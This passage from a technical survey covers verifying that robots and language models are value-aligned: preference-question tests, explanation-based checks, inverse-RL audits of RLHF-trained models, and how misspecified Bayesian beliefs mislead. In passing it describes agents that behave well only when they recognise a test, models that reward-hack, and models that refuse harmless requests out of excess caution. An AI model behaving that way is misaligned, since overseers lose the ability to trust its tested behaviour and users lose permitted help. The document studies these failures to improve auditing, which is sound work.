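The polytope can exclude a robot that would behave well. Suppose the operator's weights are (−1, −1), so she likes the short and long routes equally. The conditions then require a robot to prefer both to the detour. A robot with weights (−1, −3) always takes the long route, which suits her, but it fails because it ranks the detour above the short route. So although passing the test proves alignment, some aligned robots fail it.

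### What to ask the robot

The number of questions the test needs depends on what the robot can report. In the results below, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| What the robot reports | Questions needed | What passing can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 | Exact alignment |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k | Exact alignment |
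| The total reward it expects from chosen states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | Exact alignment |
| Which of two runs it prefers | Grows logarithmically with the precision wanted | Exact alignment, if the answers confine its weights to the polytope |
| Its action in chosen states | No finite number is enough | Never exact alignment |

Rewards in k suitably different states give a system of linear equations for the weights. Expected total rewards give the reward in a state by subtraction, but this takes an extra question for each possible next state. A preference gives one inequality directly. For the mail robot, the two questions "long or short?" and "long or detour?" reproduce the polytope exactly if the robot can report indifference. If it has to choose, a robot with an all-zero reward will pass one time in four by choosing at random.

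In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot has to reach a green cell on an island without entering the water. The operator's reward is 50 for green, −1 for white ground and −50 for blue water. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot in this environment. One checks that the robot would rather finish than wander over white cells, and the other checks that it would rather cross white cells than blue ones.

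Actions are weaker evidence because a robot that acts correctly today may act differently in the same state tomorrow. A robot that chooses at random between the long and short routes has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the long one ten times in a row. More observations make this chance smaller but never zero, so no finite number of them can prove exact alignment. This is true even if the robot is rational, because a rational robot may be indifferent between a good action and a bad one.

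With a tolerance ε on regret, a finite number of observations can be enough. The regret of the short route is 4, so with ε = 1 the robot is misaligned only if it takes that route more than a quarter of the time. A misaligned robot then has less than a 5% chance of taking the long route 11 times in a row. But this test covers only one decision. A large environment may need repeated observations in every state, and searching for the smallest adequate set of states quickly becomes intractable.

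Brown and colleagues therefore tried three heuristics for choosing the states in which to observe an action. The first selects states where the best action is much better than the average action. The second, SCOT, is a machine teaching method that selects every state along the runs that would best teach the operator's reward to a learner. The third selects only the states that produce the non-redundant rows of Δ. In random grid worlds, almost no misaligned robots passed the SCOT test. The third method needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. The first needed the most questions, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complicated. No misaligned robots passed the tests that asked for weights or preferences. Accuracy was measured only on misaligned robots, so the results do not show how often aligned robots fail.

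### When the operator cannot write down what she wants

For an operator who cannot state her reward function, Brown and colleagues build the test from her answers to preference questions.

1. A program shows her pairs of runs, choosing the pairs expected to be most informative, and uses her answers to compute a belief over reward weights.
2. It removes duplicate questions.
3. It estimates how much better the preferred run is in each remaining pair, using the average weights in the belief, and drops the pair if this gap is below ε.
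4. It removes questions whose answers follow from the others.

The robot passes if it agrees with the operator on every remaining question. The third step keeps the test from failing a robot over differences that hardly matter to her. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes human verdicts as costly but closest to the intended task, so developers also use them to train cheaper checks. Here the operator answers many questions once, and each robot then answers only a few.

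The filter can also remove too many questions. After two long choices, the belief about the mail robot's operator puts 1% on w = 0, 20% on w = 1 and 78% on w = 3. The average w is about 2.6, so the long route is better than the short one by about 3.1 points, and the question stays in the test when ε = 1. An evaluator who requires a 95% probability that the gap is at least 1 would drop the question, because the routes tie under w = 1 and only w = 3 gives a large enough gap. If it was the only question, every robot would pass. Brown and colleagues also tried a filter based on probabilities and found that the two filters performed similarly in their experiments.

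The procedure was tested in a driving simulation in which each question shows two possible paths for a car near another vehicle. A simulated human with a hidden reward function answered 100 of these questions. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only 6 of the 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy little.

The elicitation had generated more than 1,000 questions, and the program counted a robot's reward function as aligned if it agreed with the hidden one on all those with a large enough gap. The result therefore shows that six questions can give the same verdict as a very long questionnaire, but not that robots that pass have low regret, since nobody measured how they drove.

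In a pilot with real preferences, which the researchers gave themselves, accuracy peaked at 72% at about ε = 1. With a lower ε, noisy questions caused too many good reward functions to fail, and with a higher one, too few questions remained to catch the bad ones. To decide whether a reward function was really aligned, the researchers looked at one optimal run for it and judged whether the driving seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, because a reward function can produce one sensible run and still be badly wrong in situations that a sensible driver rarely reaches.

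The reward functions were chosen so that about half would be aligned, so 72% accuracy is a modest improvement on guessing. The test would be less useful where aligned robots are rare. If one robot in ten were aligned and the test misclassified 28% of both aligned and misaligned robots, only 22% of the robots that passed would be aligned.

The questions may have been part of the problem. A program learning a person's preferences often asks her to choose between two poor runs. A robot that would never do either can still fail the test because it ranks them differently than she does. When the team generated extra questions at random and answered them with the average weights, the tests became so strict that almost no reward function passed.

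### Two environments that cover all the others

So far, passing the test applies to only one environment. If the tester has a finite list of environments, she can require the robot's weights to lie in the polytopes of all of them. Brown and colleagues also prove that, for a rational robot, two specially built environments are enough to establish ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their effects are different. This result does not require the reward function to be a weighted sum of known features.

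The tester in this theorem can build any environment, including physically impossible ones, and she sees the robot's entire policy in each. She first rescales her reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, she lets the robot either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p.

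Suppose waiting in the corridor is worth 0.6 on this scale. A robot that agrees should stay if p is slightly below 0.6 and gamble if p is slightly above it. The first environment sets p slightly below each state's value, and the second sets it slightly above. If the robot always stays in the first and always gambles in the second, its own rescaled reward must lie between the two values of p in every state.

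The margin on each side is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount per step. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the margin is 0.05, so the robot must stay in the corridor when p is 0.55 and gamble when p is 0.65. An error of at most 0.05 per step adds up to at most 0.5 over a discounted run. The robot can therefore undervalue the best policy by at most 0.5 and overvalue its own choice by at most 0.5, so its regret is at most 1. The margin shrinks as γ approaches 1, falling to 0.005 at γ = 0.99, so one test covers discounts only up to the value it was designed for.

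The test uses two environments, and each reveals the robot's decision in every state, so a robot with a million states gives about two million answers. This is still fewer environments than Amin and Singh's earlier method needs to learn the robot's reward function, since that number grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

The all-zero reward is a problem here too. The proof rescales the robot's reward by dividing by the difference in reward between the best and worst states, which is zero if the reward is constant. A robot with a constant reward is indifferent between staying and gambling, so it could give all the right answers by chance and later do anything. The tester would have to rule out a constant reward separately.

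*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its program more realistic control over the environment. The program chooses from a fixed, finite set of environments with different dynamics and observes an expert in the ones it picks. It aims to learn a reward function that gives good policies across the whole set. The method learns what the expert wants but does not test a finished robot.

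### Does the robot fit the assumptions?

The tester can infer a robot's actions from its answers if she assumes the robot is rational. An irrational robot could say it prefers the long route whenever she asks and still drive over the carpet. Brown and colleagues leave relaxing this assumption to future work. They suggest that a tolerance ε can accommodate robots that are slightly irrational or have slightly wrong rewards, and that a tester who doubts the robot is rational can observe its actions instead.

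These replies work better for small, random errors than for systematic ones. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if an agent can recognise a test, no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish an aligned agent from one that complies only under test conditions. Such an agent can still be rational. Like the courier that stays in view of a camera, it may be maximising a reward that depends on being watched, a feature the tester has left out.

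Brown and colleagues consider the shared features their biggest assumption, and they defend it in three ways. The features can be as complicated as necessary, and can include the output of a neural network. Robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person does, and ask about what is missing. And if the features match only roughly, the tester can still build a useful test from a weighted sum that approximates her own reward. They read the pilot as a hint that this works, because people judged the runs by looking at images.

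The first defence shows that weighted sums are flexible, but not that the robot and the tester have the same features. The third defence abandons the proof. A tester can still ask any robot which of two runs it prefers, but if the robot's reward depends on something outside her list, its answers no longer determine what it will do elsewhere. The second defence is the most promising, although it depends on the robot noticing that something is missing from the list.

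*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the feature is on the list but the demonstrations provide little evidence about it. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't attending to it. The paper's program measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, since people tend to hold steady the things they are controlling. It then tells her it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies targeted questions and explanations to preference comparisons. Neither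 method would reveal a feature that nobody had listed, but a tester could use them to improve the belief before she builds a test from it.

### Testing the robot's explanation

A robot can also explain its learned reward to a tester, who accepts or rejects the explanation, as in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023). Suppose a self-driving car has learned from recordings in which drivers always stop for people walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog on its own. The car might have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object. All four rules fit the recordings.

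The tester picks a familiar situation, such as a person with two dogs, and asks for an explanation of its reward. The program returns the reward and a number for each feature showing how much it contributed. In a driving example from Mahmud and colleagues' *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), the combination of pedestrian and dogs gets 0.5, while dogs alone get 0.15. From the low number, the tester can tell that the car may not stop for a stray dog, even though she has never seen it meet one.

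The method starts with the belief from Bayesian REX and tests the most probable reward function. If the tester rejects an explanation, she can supply the correct one. If she doesn't, the program draws another reward function from the belief, and she says which of the two explanations is closer to her own reasoning. The program assigns zero probability to any candidate that conflicts with her answer. It then tests the most probable remaining candidate, and repeats the process until a candidate passes every question.

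When the reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient, which shows how fast the reward changes with each feature, is the list of weights. A tester who gives the correct gradient as an explanation therefore removes all ambiguity, but a tester who could write out the weights would not need the method. It is more realistic to ask the tester to rank pairs of explanations. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that each ranking of a random pair halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven rankings would remove 99% of them. Real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 ranked pairs for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

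The team compared the method with learning from ranked runs alone in five simulated domains. For learning from ranked runs alone, they used Bayesian REX when the reward was a weighted sum and T-REX when it was a neural network. Each domain's test included situations missing from the training runs, or features that always occurred together in training but not in the test. The table gives the average true reward with ranked explanations. Saliency maps here are the absolute values of the gradient.

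| Domain | Ranked runs only | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a safe road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Accuracy stopped improving after 128 ranked runs with weighted sums and 1,024 with neural networks, so more runs would not have closed the gap. Policies learned with gradients came close to the best possible reward in four domains. But a bad explanation can be worse than none. The saliency maps showed the tester that dogs mattered but not whether the reward for them was positive or negative, and the resulting policies did far worse than those learned without explanations.

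Mahmud and colleagues say that value alignment verification cannot check behaviour in novel situations. The claim is too strong for the two-environment theorem, but fair for tests an ordinary tester could carry out. Their own method has a different weakness, its heavy reliance on the tester. The experiments simulated her answers, and the analysis assumes she never makes a mistake. Under the strict rule for weighted sums, one wrong ranking can permanently eliminate the true reward function. The 2024 paper leaves guarantees for fallible testers to future work.

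*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives some evidence about how people judge reward functions. Its participants chose between reward functions, sometimes with a visualisation and a score for how well each function matched given preferences over runs. 73% liked having both aids best, but three participants made no mistakes when they saw only the reward function, and they were faster without the aids.

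## Auditing a language model by inferring its objective

A robot with a short list of feature weights could report them. A language model has billions of parameters, none of them labelled as a goal, but an auditor can collect its answers and infer a reward function that would explain them. The resulting belief is about what the model pursues, so someone still has to compare it with what the operator wants before certifying alignment.

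Developers often shape a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews ways to improve this process with inverse reinforcement learning. An auditor instead starts with the finished model and infers the reward.

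### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, start with a language model and a copy that RLHF has made less toxic. Both complete the same prompts, which come from a public collection for testing toxicity. For every prompt, the auditor counts the trained copy's completion, o⁺, as preferred to the original's, o⁻. A candidate reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that the model itself computes from the text. A candidate gives each recorded preference the probability

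$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))\big)}$$

This is the Boltzmann model with two options, often called the Bradley–Terry model, and α plays the role of β.

The trained copy never chooses between completions, so the formula needs some justification. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) give one for a similar method in *IR³*. If RLHF fully optimises its objective, the trained model's probability for a completion is proportional to the original's probability times exp(R/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. Given one completion from each model in random order, the probability that a particular one came from the trained model then depends only on the difference in reward, as in the formula above, because the original's probabilities cancel. The inferred reward is therefore the one that best distinguishes the two models' completions.

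The audit can therefore detect only what RLHF changed. If the original model already flattered its users and RLHF didn't change that, the flattery cancels out. Real training also stops short of the optimum and has side effects. If it made answers shorter, brevity may appear in the inferred objective even though nobody rewarded it. The auditor also needs the original model, which outsiders may not have.

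Bou and colleagues start from a normal prior with mean zero for every weight. They approximate the belief with a separate normal distribution for each weight, using the variational approach described earlier. They split the pairs into five equal rounds, and the belief from each round becomes the prior for the next.

The main experiments used six models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. A known toxicity classifier supplied the reward for RLHF, so the team could check the inferred reward against it. Before RLHF, between 12% and 26% of each model's completions on a fixed set of high-risk prompts were toxic. RLHF reduced this to 2% or less for most models. The revised paper adds an 8-billion-parameter model and a second task, in which the known objective was an existing reward model for helpfulness.

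| | Toxicity, Llama 1B | Toxicity, Llama 8B | Helpfulness, Llama 1B | Helpfulness, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant of the belief | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |
| Log-determinant per weight | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.38 | −0.29 |

For toxicity, AUROC is the chance that a random harmless text gets a higher inferred reward than a random toxic one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The larger model made toxicity easier to recover but hardly changed the results for helpfulness.

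The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, and a lower value means a narrower belief. Bou and colleagues take the larger model's lower values as a sign that its reward is easier to identify, but a sum over more weights will usually have a larger magnitude. The two Llama models represent text with 2,048 and 4,096 numbers, and the last row of the table divides each log-determinant by the model's count. If both audits used the same prior variance, the typical weight is less certain in the larger model.

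### Why the belief shrinks

In the toxicity task, the log-determinant fell in every round. Bou and colleagues call this concrete evidence that the ambiguity is going down, and say that a rise would flag conflicting data or a reward of the wrong form. Their own formulas do not support either reading. They do not give the following calculation, but it comes from setting the derivative of their objective to zero. At the best-fitting approximation, the variance of each weight j satisfies

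$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{old}}^2} + \alpha^2\sum_i d_{ij}^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s_i(1-s_i)\big]$$

Here d_ij is the difference in feature j between the two completions in pair i, and s_i is the probability of the preference recorded for that pair under a given set of weights. The average is over the new belief.

No term in the sum can be negative, so the variance can't grow. Swapping the label on a pair reverses the sign of d and turns s into 1 − s, but leaves the term unchanged. The labels affect the belief's width only by changing where it is centered. The belief would therefore also narrow in every round if an auditor chose the preferred completions by coin toss. If it ever widened, the program probably stopped before reaching the optimum.

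An example with a single weight shows how little we can learn from the belief's width. The prior variance and α are both 1, and there are 100 pairs whose members differ by one unit in the feature. The values in the table come from approximating the belief with a bell curve centered at its most probable value.

| Pairs in which the preferred text has more of the feature | Most probable weight | Variance | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind |
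|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 3.36 | 0.24 | 100% |
| 75 of 100 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 0.04 | 50% |

The belief is narrowest when the labels contradict one another most. With evenly split labels, s is 0.5 for every pair, so the 100 pairs add 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the prior precision of 1, and the variance is 1/26. With unanimous labels, s is about 0.97, so each pair adds only about 0.03, and the variance is 1/4.2.

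If a fixed weight produced the labels, an even split is good evidence that the weight is close to zero. But the auditor can't tell from the width whether the audit has found the objective or the features are unrelated to it.

Fitting a separate bell curve to each weight can also hide the ambiguity that the audit is supposed to measure. If swear words and exclamation marks always rise and fall together in the pairs, the pairs give information only about the sum of the two weights. With 100 evenly split pairs, each weight should keep a variance of 0.51, and the difference between the weights should be as uncertain as it was at the start, but the separate bell curves give each weight a variance of 0.04. An auditor relying on them would be far too sure of the reward for a text with exclamation marks but no swearing.

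### Results that random labels could not produce

Accuracy on new pairs is better evidence, because it would be 50% if the labels were random. An accuracy of 75% shows that the inferred reward captures some real difference between the models, but not that the difference is toxicity. The AUROC on single texts tests this by measuring how well the reward separates texts by toxicity, and 0.83 and 0.92 are respectable scores for a weighted sum.

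The revised paper also compares one round of updating with all five on the smaller Llama model.

| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration error on single texts | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The belief became much narrower, while accuracy on pairs fell slightly and the single-text scores improved a little. Bou and colleagues conclude that the five rounds remove ambiguity that accuracy alone does not reveal. The calculation above gives a simpler explanation, since the width would have fallen anyway. Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same belief whether the pairs arrive in one batch or in five, so any benefit must come from extra data or from how the approximation behaves, rather than from the rounds themselves.

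Calibration could also be evidence for the belief. About 90% of the pairs to which the belief gives a 90% probability should turn out as predicted. However, the team rescaled the probabilities before checking them, using Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to observed frequencies. The reported Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, shows that the rescaling mattered. A pair that the reward ranks wrongly has a squared error of at least 0.25, so an accuracy of 75.2% implies a Brier score of at least 0.062, but the reported score for pairs is 0.053. The probabilities behind that score can't be the ones behind the accuracy figure, so they are weak evidence of whether the belief itself has the right width. The paper also warns that the smaller models can look calibrated without being informative.

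The paper reports a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's inferred reward and the text's distance from the training data, not between the inferred reward and the true one. When each feature's weight has a separate bell curve, the variance of the reward is the sum of σ_j²φ_j² over the features, where σ_j² is the variance of the weight and φ_j is the value of the feature. The team had rescaled every feature to have mean zero and variance one, so the squared distance from the centre of the data is roughly the sum of φ_j². If the variances of the weights are similar, the two sums have to rise together, whatever the labels were. The correlation confirms that the variance can flag unfamiliar text.

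To test this use, the team inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured which signal best separated the affected completions from the others. The toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.58. The average inferred reward reached 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of that reward reached 0.86 to 0.88. This result is useful, but distance from the training data, which the team did not include in the comparison, would probably have done about as well. The keywords were also new to the audit. A shortcut that the model had learned during RLHF would be common in the pairs, so high variance would probably not reveal it.

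Retraining is the most demanding test. The team reran RLHF on the original model using the inferred rewards. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, the completions were fluent and on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier, which would be very unlikely with random labels.

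Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrower belief, but retraining used only the average weights, not the belief's width. Adding pairs improved the average and narrowed the belief at the same time. Repeating the audit with shuffled labels would separate the two explanations, because the belief would still narrow while the retrained model should fail.

The team could score the audit only because they had chosen the objective themselves. If a deployed model's objective is unknown, an auditor could still measure accuracy on new pairs and check whether a retrained model behaves like the audited one, but could not compare the inferred reward with the real one. An auditor who did not suspect toxicity would also not know to sort the test texts by it.

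### Audits that recover a single reward

Before the Alignment Auditor, members of the same group tried to infer a model's objective without learning a belief over candidates. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fitted one reward function to each of two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They searched for a reward function that ranks non-toxic outputs of the trained model above toxic outputs of the original, penalising mistakes more heavily than they rewarded correct rankings. Someone has to sort the outputs by toxicity first, so the method can confirm a suspected objective but is poor at discovering an unknown one.

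The inferred rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The team then used the rewards to retrain the original models.

| Toxicity probability of completions | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the known reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| RLHF with a reward inferred from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

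For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked as well as the original reward. The larger model's result is much weaker evidence, because the original reward had barely reduced its toxicity. When the first round of RLHF had gone badly, the reward inferred from the smaller model was no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect bad training. However, an auditor who didn't know the original reward could not easily tell whether the training or the audit had failed.

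Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified toxicity about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some punished toxic text heavily, while others mostly rewarded harmless text. They consider this a strength, since a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That is reasonable for training a new model, but in an audit it confuses the two beliefs, because the developer's needs are not evidence about which reward the model is pursuing. The 60 versions also come from a single training run, so the number that share a feature is not a probability.

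In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that this recovers a detoxified model's reward better than standard methods and makes retraining more effective. Near-ties are informative, but they are also the pairs for which s(1 − s) is largest, so in an audit that tracked the width of a belief, using mostly near-ties would make that width shrink especially fast.

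The audit by Beigi and colleagues goes beyond toxicity. They studied models with three known faults: exploiting an artificial reward, writing needlessly long answers, and refusing harmless requests out of caution. Their method needs only samples from the trained and original models. It proceeds in three steps:

1. A separate network learns to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains several of the original's. Its score is the inferred reward.
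2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, splits the score into a sum of contributions. People interpret a feature by reading the answers that activate it most.
3. The program takes a small set of answers known to exploit the reward and flags every feature that raises the score on them and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual.

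The inferred rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the known ones. Unlike the 0.989, this figure compares the inferred reward with the true one. Models retrained on the inferred rewards had win rates within two percentage points of 50% against the audited models. The flagged features identified exploitative answers with a precision above 90%.

In the third step, the operator has to judge which answers count as exploitation. This step can explain a fault that people have already noticed, but nothing would lead it to flag a fault that appears in none of the examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards could explain the same behaviour, but argue that they need only one that explains it faithfully and supports stable repairs. One such reward may be enough to fix a known fault, but not to certify the model's alignment.

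### Uncertain rewards built for training

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps some uncertainty about the reward but uses it to train models. The method adapts AVRIL, whose intervals were much too narrow in the grid-world tests described earlier. A network reads a text and outputs a mean and standard deviation for the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word). It can learn from demonstrations alone or from pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

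On three sets of human preferences, the version trained on pairs predicted the preferred text more often than a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 7.3 percentage points, but they mostly disappeared when Cai and colleagues used the rewards to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters. On harmlessness, the model fine-tuned with the new reward won 9.2% of comparisons, lost 9.1% and tied the rest.

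None of these tests checks the standard deviations, and even accurate ones would not be enough for a regret bound, because a separate mean and standard deviation for each token leaves out how the errors are correlated. If each of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 1, the total reward has a standard deviation of 10 when the errors are independent and 100 when they are perfectly correlated. A belief over whole reward functions captures these correlations, because each sampled function scores every token.

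The method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) infers a reward from human demonstrations and expresses it using named features of a response. It is also meant for training, but its reward represents what people want. If an auditor described a model's inferred objective with the same features, people could read the two side by side. Differences in the feature weights would not by themselves prove misalignment, so the auditor has to use regret to compare them.

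### Combining the two beliefs

For example, suppose an audit of the mail robot gives a 90% probability that it dislikes carpet with w = 3 and a 10% probability that it does not mind carpet (w = 0). The robot takes the long route if w = 3 and the short route if w = 0. Under the belief about the operator after she has chosen the long route twice, the long route has zero regret with probability 98.8% and the short route with probability 21.5%. If the beliefs about the robot and the operator are independent, the probability of zero regret is 0.9 × 98.8% + 0.1 × 21.5%, or about 91%. The 95% certificate fails, although it would hold for a robot that was certain to take the long route.

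The evaluator needs the audit only for buildings where she cannot see which route the robot takes. In those buildings, uncertainty in the audit weakens the certificate.

These language-model audits all omit the second half of the calculation. They compare the inferred reward with the classifier or reward model used in training, which is a stand-in for what the operator wants. If the toxicity classifier wrongly penalised people for quoting abuse they had received, a perfect audit would recover that penalty and find that the inferred reward matched the classifier.

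## When the true intent is not among the candidates

All of the mail robot's candidate specifications assume that only time and carpet matter, and they differ over how much the operator minds the carpet. Suppose the long route passes a glass-walled meeting room, and the operator dislikes having the robot roll by during a meeting. More feedback will still make the evaluator more confident in one of the candidates, even though none of them includes meetings.

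### Where the belief settles

The candidate that gains is the one that predicts the feedback best. Statisticians measure how badly a candidate r predicts by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true source of the data:

$$D(P_0\,\|\,P_r)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\big[\ln P_0(x)-\ln P_r(x)\big]$$

Here P₀(x) is the true probability of a piece of feedback x, and P_r(x) is its probability under the candidate. The divergence is zero for perfect predictions and positive otherwise. Each piece of feedback multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of its probabilities under them, so on average the logarithm of the odds changes by the difference between their divergences. With independent feedback, the odds in favour of the candidate with the smaller divergence grow exponentially, even if both are wrong.

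This argument is enough for a short list of candidates. Robert Berk published an early general version in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a version for very large sets. Their result requires that the prior put enough probability near the closest candidate and that the set not be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show with examples that the usual condition on the prior is not sufficient when the truth is not among the candidates. A review, *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), cites simulations in which the belief settled on a blend of candidates instead of the single closest one.

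The closest candidate is sometimes good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone who fits a curve through noisy points and wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the right curve. A certificate has no such guarantee in general, because the divergence measures how well a candidate predicts choices, and a candidate can predict choices fairly well but score policies badly.

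If two candidates are equally close, the belief may never settle. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a coin example that translates easily to the mail robot. Suppose the operator has w = 1, so she picks each route half the time, but the list contains only w = 0 and w = 2. Each long choice multiplies the odds in favour of w = 2 by 7.4, and each short choice divides them by the same factor. After 100 choices, one route will typically lead by about ten, which puts the odds at 485 million to one in favour of one candidate. As the lead shifts from the long route to the short one, the evaluator goes from near-certainty that "always long" has no regret to near-certainty that its regret is 2.

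A belief can settle and still have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) show in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that credible sets, which hold a chosen share of the belief, are not valid confidence sets if the model is wrong. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), their coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level even if the quantity of interest is still identifiable.

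To see why, suppose a random half of weeks are filled with meetings, the operator picks a route five times a week, and w can take any value. Her five choices within a week nearly always agree, but the feedback model counts them as independent evidence. The estimate of w then varies between datasets about 2.2 times as much as the belief's width implies, and with many weeks of data a 95% credible interval contains the closest value of w only about 63% of the time. That closest value is 1 whatever the operator's own w is, so even the intervals that contain it can be misleading.

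### Twenty choices, half of them during meetings

Suppose the operator has w = 3 and loses another 8 points whenever the robot passes a meeting. Without a meeting, the long route scores −6 and the short one −10, so she prefers the long route by 4 points. During a meeting, the long route scores −14 and the short one still scores −10, so she prefers the short route by 4 points. With β = 1, she picks the better route 98.2% of the time in both cases.

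She makes 20 choices, ten of them during meetings. She picks the short route during the meetings and the long one otherwise. An operator like her would do this in 70% of such trials.

| w | Predicted chance of a long choice | Divergence per choice | Belief after 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 1.04 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 99.98% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 1.93 | almost zero |

The divergences of w = 0 and w = 1 differ by 0.434, so on average each choice multiplies the odds in favour of w = 1 by e^0.434, or 1.54. After 20 choices the odds are about 5,900 to 1.

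The evaluator now certifies with 99.98% confidence that "always long" has zero regret, but this policy loses the operator 4 points on every trip during a meeting. If half of all trips fall during meetings, its true regret is 2 points per trip. "Always short" and a robot that tosses a coin would get the same certificate, since the two routes tie under w = 1. Their true regret is also 2 points per trip.

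The overall rate of long choices does not reveal the problem, because w = 1 predicts ten long choices in 20 trips and ten occurred. If the evaluator's log contains only the routes, w = 1 fits it perfectly, with a divergence of zero. The divergence of 0.60 in the table appears only if the log also records which trips took place during meetings. An evaluator who separates those trips from the rest will see the problem. If the ten long choices were scattered at random over the 20 trips, the chance that none would fall during a meeting is 1 in 184,756.

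These 20 choices are strong evidence for the operator's real preferences, but those preferences are not on the list of candidates. The choices are 729,000 times as probable under the real preferences as under w = 1. If the evaluator had included those preferences with a prior of only one in 10,000, their posterior probability would have been about 220 times that of w = 1.

### Twenty choices with no meetings

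Suppose the same operator gives all her feedback early in the morning, before any meetings, and picks the long route 20 times. The belief settles on w = 3, which becomes 729,000 times as probable as w = 1, while the probability of w = 0 falls almost to zero. "Always long" is then certified, with near certainty, to have zero regret, but it is just as wrong as before.

This time the closest candidate has a divergence of zero. When there is no meeting, w = 3 gives each choice the same probability that the operator's full preferences do, so neither splitting the data nor observing another thousand such mornings will reveal an error. The dislike of interruptions is identifiable from choices made during meetings but not from these.

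An evaluator who knows where to look can find evidence of the omission in the mixed feedback. The morning feedback contains no such evidence, so she has to collect different feedback.

### Does any candidate explain the feedback?

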